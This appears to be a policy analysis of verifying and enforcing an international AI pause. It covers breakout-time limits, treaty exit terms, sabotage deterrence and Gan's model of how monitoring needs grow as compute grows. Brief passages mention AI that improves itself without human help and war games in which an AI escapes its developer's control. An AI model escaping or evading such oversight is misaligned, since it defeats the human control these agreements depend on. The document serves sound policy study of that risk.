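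Most proposals cap training compute or cluster size. One proposal from September 2026 would instead set the limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a specified amount of time to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. It defines gravely dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or could help someone carry out a biological attack.

The proposal recommends an estimated breakout time of two to three years. It sets a minimum of one year in practice, because governments react slowly, and adds the rest as a margin for error. Negotiators could reach the target by restricting models, chips or both. Permitting a strong model and a small number of chips might leave the same breakout time as permitting a weaker model and twice as many chips. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authority in charge would tighten the limits to restore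 the margin.

A fixed capability limit may still leave a violator dangerously close to the next level, even if the models it allows are harmless in themselves, because each further step takes less time as AI helps more with AI research. For this reason, the proposal would have governments delete the strongest existing models, including GPT-6.

Deleting models can gain only limited time, because violators could fall back on models that anyone can download. The author estimated that these were six to eight months behind the leading models and expected self-improving AI within one or two years at the current pace. Deleting every stronger model would then leave a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months with today's chips. A longer breakout time would require fewer chips or limits on research.

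#### The Iran nuclear deal

The model for this proposal is the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Its negotiators capped Iran's centrifuges, its stock of enriched uranium and the level of enrichment. They chose the caps so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the caps.

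The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits about a year later. In February 2023 an American defence official put Iran's breakout time at about twelve days. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States joined the attack, striking sites that included the enrichment plant at Fordow.

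According to the AI proposal, the Iran nuclear deal collapsed for political reasons that had little to do with the breakout target. The limits did hold while both sides wanted them, and the first to leave was the United States, whose own nuclear programme the deal did not restrict. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that breakout limits are technically unworkable. But an AI agreement would also depend on elected governments and changing leaders, and a well-chosen target would give them no reason to stay. Iran also kept what it had learned about better centrifuges, so its breakout time ended up much shorter than it had been before the deal.

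Breakout time is also much easier to calculate for uranium than for AI. Inspectors can weigh the stock and count the centrifuges, and enriching one kilogram does not speed up the next. AI can speed up its own development, and nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs. Two competent teams could give estimates that differ by years for the same declared chips and models. The parties would then have to negotiate over the estimate as well as the target.

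### How states have left arms-control treaties

North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In December 2002 it expelled the IAEA's inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

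Other governments had almost four years between North Korea's expulsion of inspectors and its first nuclear test. They spent most of that time negotiating, and the United Nations Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. More warning would probably not have changed the result, because no government wanted to risk a war on the Korean peninsula.

The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, was lawful and orderly. President Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, citing the threat of attack by terrorists and hostile states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and construction of a missile-defence site in Alaska began two days later. Russia called the decision a mistake and abandoned another arms treaty, START II, but did not try to stop the construction. The United States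 had used the notice period to prepare, but it did not install the first interceptor until 2004. A state leaving an AI agreement could also prepare during its notice period, and it would not have to wait for hardware because it would already have the chips.

Russia chose something in between when it suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia had already refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic. Now it stopped sharing data, but promised to stay within the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

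A similar suspension of an AI agreement would be harder to tolerate. Governments can still use satellites to count missile silos and submarines after inspectors leave, but satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is answering customers' requests or training a forbidden model. Other governments would have to decide, without any evidence of forbidden training, whether to treat the expulsion of inspectors as a breakout.

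### Exit terms

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is shorter than those in most of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites (it would rank at the 28th percentile). Finke is mainly concerned that a member may need to leave lawfully in time to respond to a state outside the agreement that is catching up. Scher and colleagues worry more that the departing state will race for superintelligence, and their draft requires twelve months' notice.

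During those twelve months, the state would have to hand over or disable every chip cluster above the limit, along with its advanced chip-making equipment, so a state that complied would lack the chips to break out. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The MIRI researchers say these terms go beyond what they readily find in past treaties.

A great power seems very unlikely to comply with a requirement to surrender its chips before leaving. The United States would not have given up its missile industry in order to leave the ABM Treaty. The terms could still expose a government's intentions, because giving notice but refusing to surrender its chips would reveal its plans up to a year before the notice ran out. There would be no such warning if a government simply expelled the inspectors.

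Strict terms could also discourage states from joining. Finke argues that governments' assessments of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, so they will want a plausible way out, and that too little room for national decisions makes violations more likely. Even if the agreement has no withdrawal clause, a state can sometimes leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties because of a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks one likely case is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

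### Chips within a rival's reach

Plan A would use chips as a guarantee against breakout. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and stop sending the codes that keep its chips running. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. Kokotajlo wants everyone to end up roughly where they started if the deal breaks down, so that nobody races with the computing power that the deal allowed them to build.

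The MIRI researchers mention similar options but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that can permanently shut down each other's clusters, or require several countries to approve each chip's continued operation. They could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

Placing a state's data centres abroad helps because the state cannot secretly move a large data centre home, even if it manages to disable the locks on its chips in secret. It could still send troops to defend the site, or copy the models before the site was destroyed. Forethought suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. It also considers delays of days potentially fatal in the later years of Plan A, because an intelligence explosion could then be over within days.

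Forethought's greatest doubt is whether the injured state would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation. The same expectation would undermine Plan A, since a state that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. To stop the violator from rebuilding, the injured state would also have to destroy factories and robots, which Plan A's economy would depend on.

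China would have a particular reason to hesitate. By Forethought's figures, it would have 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States would have 35%. If both sides destroyed everything except the chips in storage, China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth. This arrangement reassures American leaders that they would regain their lead if the agreement broke down, but it also weakens China's threat to punish an American breakout.

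Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked it.

More countries would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, it might place some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout without China's help, and China and Europe could break out together. The host countries, Mongolia and Canada, would also have to accept sites that a foreign power had permission to destroy.

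A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario objects that it leaves two countries able to cripple each other without giving them rules for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, and the governments have to decide whether to allow more research. Neither would want to risk its economy over such a disagreement. The MIRI draft does include a procedure, which requires a state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An executive council can then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council's first members would be the United States and China, so it would be weakest in a dispute between them.

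These arrangements would probably be needed, since the scenario itself gives the deal about even odds of failing or seriously degrading. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects more broadly that the scenario assumes the political transformation the plan depends on.

### Selling chips but not the machines that make them

A state could join an agreement, use its membership to build up an AI industry, and then leave. The treaty notes published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, therefore recommend stricter limits on sales of chip-making equipment than on sales of chips. Chip sales between members would normally be approved, but equipment sales would not have the same presumption of approval.

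AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a state that leaves the agreement with a large stock will see its advantage fade. A factory can keep supplying new chips for much longer. Restricting chipmaking equipment would do little to stop a breakout that succeeds within months on existing chips, but it could prevent a quick breakout from turning into a long race on equal terms.

The rule is most useful for countries that do not yet have advanced chip factories. It is less useful for China, which already makes AI chips and is trying to replace its foreign suppliers. Buyers would also have to depend permanently on countries that could cut off their supply, so they would need reliable access to chips in return.

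### Sanctions

Sanctions work slowly compared with a breakout. North Korea shows that a determined government can withstand them for years, and a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage within months may not care how they affect its trade three years later.

An embargo on chips, spare parts and chip-making equipment would have a more direct effect, because it would keep the violator from replacing failed chips or adding more. It would not affect chips already installed, so sanctions are a reasonable response to a state that has to rebuild its supply but a poor one to a state with 80 million working chips.

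### Deterrence by sabotage

The remaining answer is to threaten the project itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version mutual assured AI malfunction. They argue that states which understand the stakes will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their security, and that expecting sabotage could deter each state from racing.

The case for deterrence depends on how vulnerable AI projects are. Large data centres are expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace. A rival could begin with a cyberattack that corrupts a training run or disables the cooling system, and use missiles only if that failed. An inspected agreement would make such attacks easier, since its declarations would list where the chips are. Even if an attack might fail, the threat of one could deter a state that expected to lose more than it gained by breaking out.

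The MIRI draft writes such threats into the agreement as "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. A state would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, and would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues prefer to state this openly because they think clear consequences deter better than implied ones.

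#### How much time an attack would buy

In one published model of strikes on AI data centres, the strikes delay a determined country but do not stop it. In an unrestrained race, new chips arrive so fast that destroying even 90% of the existing ones has little lasting effect. Attacks on chip factories cause much longer delays, but only if they come early. An attack in the last year of development delays superintelligence by at most three years in every scenario. The attacker would also have to hit several dozen targets, and the victim could recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to its best developer.

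These results probably understate what an attack could achieve after a pause. The model assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing, but a state that had just broken the agreement would face an embargo. Under the MIRI draft, it would also start with weaker AI and so need more time. The pessimistic results are more appropriate under Plan A, because computing power would be plentiful and a violator would already have expert-level AI.

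#### Escalation

The successful precedents are attacks on weaker countries. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and Iran still had none when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but decided against it.

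The two countries best able to break out of an AI agreement both have nuclear weapons. A government might attack anyway if it believed that superintelligence would kill everyone or leave it defenceless. James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that human-level AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If so, a breakout would be less decisive than the advocates of sabotage fear, and attacking a nuclear power would remain as dangerous as it is now. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) presents the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues as an example of hype about military AI.

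Fearon's argument is about the balance of power between states. It offers little reassurance to a government that mainly fears losing control of the AI, because nuclear weapons do not deter accidents.

#### Hardened sites

A state that expected an attack could disconnect its computers from outside networks, surround its data centres with air defences, or build them underground. An underground data centre would still need electricity and cooling, which usually require equipment on the surface. Attackers could disable the site by damaging that equipment, without reaching the chips, though the owner might repair it within weeks. The state could also spread its chips over more sites, which would give attackers more targets to hit but would slow training.

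The models are harder to destroy than the chips because a portable drive can hold a copy of the weights. An attack after the decisive training run would leave the violator with a dangerous model and fewer chips to run it on.

#### Unclear red lines

A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. Possible triggers include the expulsion of inspectors, the first training run above the limit, and evidence that superintelligence is near. An expulsion is easy to see but may turn out to be a suspension like Russia's. Evidence that superintelligence is near would justify a much stronger response, but it might arrive too late or be impossible for outsiders to interpret.

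Sarah Kreps, writing in the same Perry World House collection, thinks the main danger in the AI race is a long period of technological ambiguity, which makes miscalculation more likely. The MIRI draft allows protective actions on credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. That wording could allow an attack on a government that only wanted to renegotiate. A precise trigger would reduce this danger, but a violator would also know how far it could safely go.

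### States that never join

A country that never signed could also cause a pause to fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In a post about non-members, MIRI argues that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could hold everyone else back, because virtually no outsider could make leading AI chips without the coalition. Members would refuse to sell outsiders chips or chip-making machines, and would monitor what outsiders did on rented chips. The notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* add that members could ban such rentals. Existing chips outside the coalition would gradually wear out.

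MIRI would combine these restrictions with incentives. Members would get access to supervised computing power, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from non-members. It would also forbid its citizens to assist banned research abroad, and it would fund safer jobs for former AI developers, since a few experienced researchers could make a great difference to a small programme.

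How well an embargo works depends on how many chips are outside the agreement when it begins. About 200,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's stock in 2026, could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in less than five months. About 80 could pass MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a year. An embargo can keep a small country from competing with today's largest developers, but it cannot keep the country below MIRI's limit if it already has a modest data centre. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of advanced chips joins.

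Research outside the coalition is harder to contain. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a non-member needs, although MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. Researchers in non-member countries could also publish their methods, which would help violators everywhere.

Non-members can also weaken the agreement without building anything dangerous. Each non-member adds to the cost of monitoring and gives members a place to move forbidden research. If a non-member appeared to be catching up, a member could cite that as the extraordinary event that justified leaving.

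## How much warning deterrence needs

The threat of retaliation deters a secret project only if other states can find the project and respond before it becomes decisive. In November 2026, Gan published a model that estimates how much time they would have and how that time changes during a pause. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower, have promised to stop making AI more capable. Each can keep its promise or secretly carry on.

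### How a follower catches up

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability, *F*, grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)<sup>*ε*</sup>.

Here *t* is time in months, *K* is the leader's installed compute and *x* is the share of it used for research on more capable models. The exponent *ε* represents diminishing returns. Gan sets it to 0.5, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. The factor *φ*(*F*) is research productivity, which rises with capability because AI helps with AI research. Productivity is ten times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, with or without a pause.

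The follower's capability, *F*<sub>B</sub>, grows in two ways:

d*F*<sub>B</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>B</sub> × e<sup>*γt*</sup> × *φ*(*F*<sub>B</sub>)/*φ*(0) + *δ* × max(*F* − *F*<sub>B</sub>, 0).

The first term is the follower's own research. *a*<sub>B</sub> is the speed of that research at the start for a country at 0 on the scale. The factor e<sup>*γt*</sup> is the growth in the follower's research capacity since then, and the ratio *φ*(*F*<sub>B</sub>)/*φ*(0) adjusts for how much its current models help. If compute doubles every six months and *ε* is 0.5, research capacity doubles every year, so *γ* is about 0.058 a month.

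The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month it closes a fraction *δ* of the gap between them. The "max" stops diffusion once the follower has caught up.

Diffusion gives a leader that stops more time than the size of its lead suggests. A follower six months behind copies quickly at first, but as the gap narrows there is less to copy, and it has to cover the last stretch mainly through its own slower research. If that research runs at a constant speed *a* and the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up in

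(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Gan assumes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, and chooses *a*<sub>B</sub> and *δ* to fit them. With these values, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress, a share that nobody has measured directly.

### The response window

Gan defines the follower's response window as

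catch-up time − implementation delay,

where the delay is the time the leader needs to restart its own programme after discovering the violation. This window opens when the cheating begins, so it has to cover the search for the project as well. It is therefore longer than the response window in the sense used so far, which starts at discovery.

At the start of the pause, with no implementation delay, the window is 12 months. If both countries comply, neither advances and the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. After 24 months each has 16 times as much compute, and the follower's own research would run four times as fast if it resumed. The follower would then catch up in 5.74 months.

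Detection that is fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow later. Suppose that inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme. If the programme began on the first day of the pause, they would find it two months before the follower caught up. If it began after a year, the follower would catch up in 8.61 months, before they found it. A government that tracked only the size of its lead would not notice that the catch-up time had shortened.

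### When monitoring is worth its cost

Gan then asks whether two governments would agree to a pause and comply with it. Each prefers a mutual pause to a race, but would do best if it advanced secretly while the other waited. In the worked example, a country's payoff is 3.2 if it advances undetected while the other waits, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs combine the value of survival and strategic control with the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance.

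If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. A cheater therefore gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not, while a country that complies gets 2.5. Complying is the better choice if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, because cheating then yields no more than 2.5 on average.

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month while a violation is under way. The chance that monitoring misses a violation throughout a window of *w* months is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Write *C* for the payoff from a mutual pause, *U* for an undetected advance and *R* for a race. Monitoring deters cheating if

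*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*U* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

The quantity *ξ* measures the temptation to cheat, and here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring in exact proportion.

Each country also has to pay for the monitoring, at a cost of *η* per unit of intensity. It will sign only if the bill is no larger than its gain from cooperating, *C* − *R*. Cooperation is therefore possible when

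*η* × *ξ*/*w* ≤ *C* − *R*.

The left side is the cost of the minimum monitoring needed to deter a secret advance, and the right side is what a country gains by pausing instead of racing. If the countries differ, monitoring must be strong enough to deter the one that is harder to deter, at a cost both will accept. Even then, the countries may still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

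Gan sets *η* at 27. The smallest window that satisfies the condition, which Gan calls the critical window, is then 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
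| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. Enough monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would leave both countries worse off than a race, which is worth 1.0.

Several changes would move this date:

| Change to the worked case | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
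| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |

The model runs only to month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause. By then, too little time remains for a secret advance to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule.

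Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors verify this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety work adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

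If monitoring were just enough to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month, about six times as many as deterrence requires and more than three times as many as either country would pay for. The lower level of monitoring may be enough to deter a government that weighs its choices as the governments in Gan's model do, but not one that overrates its chances or expects to gain more from winning.

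### Rivals of similar strength

An agreement between similar countries leaves less time to respond. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it catches up, and growing compute speeds up all of its progress rather than a small part of it.

| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
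| Follower six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | Fails from the start |
| Equal in compute and capability, a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | Month 5.7 |
| Equal in compute and capability, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Equal in compute and capability, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | Month 22.8 |

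If the follower has equal compute, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the worked case. Halving the cost would let an agreement begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress. An agreement can begin only if that lead is at least 6.89 months.

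An uneven balance of power also shortens the agreement. In the worked case, each country gets half of the strategic control that survives a race. If the leader expected 60% instead, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the agreement would last only to month 2.9.

The rows for similar rivals may describe Plan A better than the worked case does, because Forethought expects the plan to bring China almost level with the United States in compute and fully level in methods.

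### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The cost of monitoring looks especially high. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 27 × 0.0319, or 0.86, while developing AI in a race costs it only 0.8. Plan A estimates that the first monitoring hardware would add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre. Searching for hidden sites would cost more than that, but probably not more than all AI development. If monitoring actually costs no more than half of Gan's figure, its cost does not end the agreement within the model's range.

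The harder problem may be whether any amount of spending could produce findings fast enough. In the worked case, the average time to a finding has to fall from about 31 months at the start to 15 by month 24. Past secret weapons programmes came to light after about two to 18 years.

Gan also assumes that a follower wins as soon as it passes the leader's frozen capability. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months does pass it, but then has nothing left to copy. The follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace, so the leader still reaches the top of the scale first after restarting, in month 39.6. If winning means reaching the top first, the cheating fails even without an alarm. The worked case applies only if the follower can benefit from a temporary lead before either country advances further.

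The leader's temptation to cheat gets less attention. Gan keeps the window for discovering a cheating leader at 12 months throughout the pause, although the leader's compute also grows. If 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive for the leader, its window shrinks faster than the follower's and cooperation ends in month 12.4. If the leader would need at least 15.5 months of such progress, the original date for the end of cooperation does not change.

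The game uses milder risks than the scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, a leader would rather fall behind than restart the race. A follower that knew this would not fear discovery, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once.

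This difficulty arises because the leader's only response in the model is to restart. Sanctions or sabotage could hurt the violator without requiring the leader to build something it thinks would probably kill everyone.

The length of an unrestrained race matters much less. If going from the bottom of the scale to the top took 36 months instead of 18, cooperation could hold until month 19.1. The claim that warning time shrinks as usable compute grows is therefore much more robust than any particular date.

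### What inspectors might learn

Gan counts monitoring as a use of resources and leaves out any harm a country suffers from what monitoring reveals about it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this harm is the main obstacle to arms control, and that inspection budgets are usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war.

In a model of arms control, one state might arm and another wants to check that it does not. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but they may also reveal where the inspected state is weak, which makes it easier to attack. Deterring cheating therefore requires a minimum level of openness, while keeping the inspected state safe sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

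Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side would respond. This is because good enough monitoring leaves the watching state no worse off than it would be without a deal. It would see a violation at once and respond no more slowly than it would have anyway. In Gan's model, countries can fail to agree because monitoring is expensive, and that obstacle disappears if monitoring is nearly free.

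They test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

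By these standards AI is a difficult case. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability resembles civilian technology, can be deployed quickly, or fits into many small sites, and AI chips have all these properties. They expect inspections to be less dangerous when civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would see. These conditions describe most American data centres better than Chinese ones, so the same inspection could be more dangerous for China.

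Together, the two models give a reason for agreements to expire even if monitoring is free. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a state could arm, the more closely others must watch it. If growing compute lets a secret project finish sooner, the minimum openness needed for deterrence rises throughout the pause, while the maximum a government considers safe may not. An agreement could therefore begin with inspections both sides accept and later need inspections that one of them refuses.

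### If the number of chips stops growing

Gan's time limit on the agreement depends on countries adding new chips. If they stopped adding compute when the pause began, the follower's research capacity would stay constant. Under the second growth equation, the follower would then take about 15 months to catch up, whether it started cheating in the first month or the thirtieth. The cost of monitoring would no longer end the agreement.

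A freeze preserves whatever warning time exists when it starts but doesn't add any. A follower that is six months behind, with equal compute and no diffusion, would still need only about five months to catch up, which is less than the critical window.

Slower compute growth would also help. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year. Plan A's forecasters, as quoted by Forethought, put growth from 2034 to 2040 at about 26% to 100% a year. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, cooperation could hold for a little over five years at 58% growth, which is near the middle of that range. That is about as long as Plan A's pause. At 100% growth, it would hold for about three and a half years.

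That comparison is too favourable to Plan A in one respect. Gan's worked case pauses AI at the level of an automated coder, but Plan A would pause it at the level of top human experts, where the model makes research ten times as productive for the same compute. A secret project could then close a gap of the same size much faster.

The clock also matters less for some violations than for others. Gan assumes that a secret programme benefits from the country's growing stock of compute, which is realistic if a government misuses its declared data centres. But a project in a hidden data centre has only the chips that escaped the registry, so a reliable registry affects it much as a freeze would.

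Forethought would freeze hardware from the start by banning new chips and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. It argues that governments could easily lift such a ban later, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres once companies had built them. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* adds that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms.

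Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would be a very reasonable alternative, but gave several reasons for preferring Plan A. A government can destroy a data centre, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New kinds of AI may break existing safety methods in ways that larger versions of familiar models would not. Safe designs may also need much more computing power than unsafe ones, perhaps ten times as much, and a growing stock of chips would make that possible. These arguments concern safety while the agreement lasts. On warning time, he concedes that Forethought's concern is real.

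### Acting on uncertain evidence

In Gan's model, every finding is true and public, and the injured country acts on it without hesitation. A real government would have to act on satellite images that experts interpret differently, a defector with reasons to exaggerate, or evidence of chips that nobody can locate.

Gan's payoffs imply how sure it would have to be. If the rival is cheating, restarting the race raises a government's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. If the rival is innocent and restarts in reply, it lowers the payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. Restarting is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of cheating, *q*, satisfies

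0.4*q* > 1.5(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 79%. Monitoring deters only through findings strong enough to pass this test. If half of all true findings were too weak, the countries would need twice as much monitoring for the same deterrence. That has the same effect as doubling its cost, and the agreement would fail from the start.

Missing chips could easily make an innocent government look guilty. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling may leave China unable to locate all its chips. Even if both governments wanted a deal, American officials would have trouble believing that nobody in Beijing knew where the missing chips were. He therefore thinks it is more important that the Chinese government can find these chips than that the American government can.

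There are few historical examples of quick responses to uncertain evidence. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* studies four violations, including a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that American satellites discovered in 1983. The radar was far too large to hide, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, which the ABM Treaty allowed, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States protested throughout and stayed in the treaty. In another of the four cases, Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in violation of the Treaty of Versailles well before Hitler announced it in 1935, but they did not use force to stop it.

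The political scientist Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argues that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains from a violation. He considers the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called what happens after detection the fundamental question about compliance.

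Under Gan's restart, a cheater that is caught just ends up in the race it would have faced anyway. A harsher response would reduce the need for monitoring. If a cheater expected a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0 when caught, a 22% chance of detection would deter it, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months, and cooperation could hold until about month 30. But the threat works only if the cheater believes the injured country will carry it out, and harsher measures usually do more harm to the injured country too.

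Plan A relies on a very harsh response, destroying the violator's data centres. Kokotajlo wants this to be so damaging that no government would do it over an ordinary dispute. He accepts that governments may then also hold back in a serious but unclear case. Suppose a new American president says researchers have made superintelligence safe and lets companies go ahead. Other governments doubt this but think things will probably be fine. They might be unwilling to wreck the world economy to prevent an unlikely disaster, and the United States would go ahead despite their threats. Kokotajlo considers even this better than an unrestrained race, because everyone would have had several years to examine the evidence.

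The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. According to Kokotajlo, the American and Chinese players quite often agree to shut AI down, but usually only after something drastic has happened, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, and by then it is usually too late. Most of the games begin a few months before AI automates its own development, with no agreement in place, so they may understate how fast governments would act if inspectors and procedures were ready. Still, the games suggest that leaders act more readily on a disaster than on a warning.

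Governments could spend less time arguing over a finding if they agreed in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. An analysis in War on the Rocks proposes this, along with a jointly governed technical body that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access to a site when they did not match. In Gan's worked case, each month saved between a finding and the response extends the agreement by about four months. But an automatic response removes the chance to discover that the finding was wrong before acting on it, so the parties would need a first step that they could take within days and reverse if the accused state turned out to be innocent, such as suspending chip deliveries.

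## How a remedy for one threat affects the others

The table rates the main measures against each route.

| Measure | Private evasion | Covert state programme | Overt breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Strong: unrecorded chips become hard to buy | Partial: a state can falsify records or hoard chips beforehand | No help: the chips are already declared |
| Gathering chips in monitored sites | Strong: few chips remain outside | Partial: a state can hold some back | No help: leaves a large stock to seize |
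| Checks on what declared chips do | Partial: short runs may escape notice | Partial: they do not reach hidden chips | No help: the inspectors have gone |
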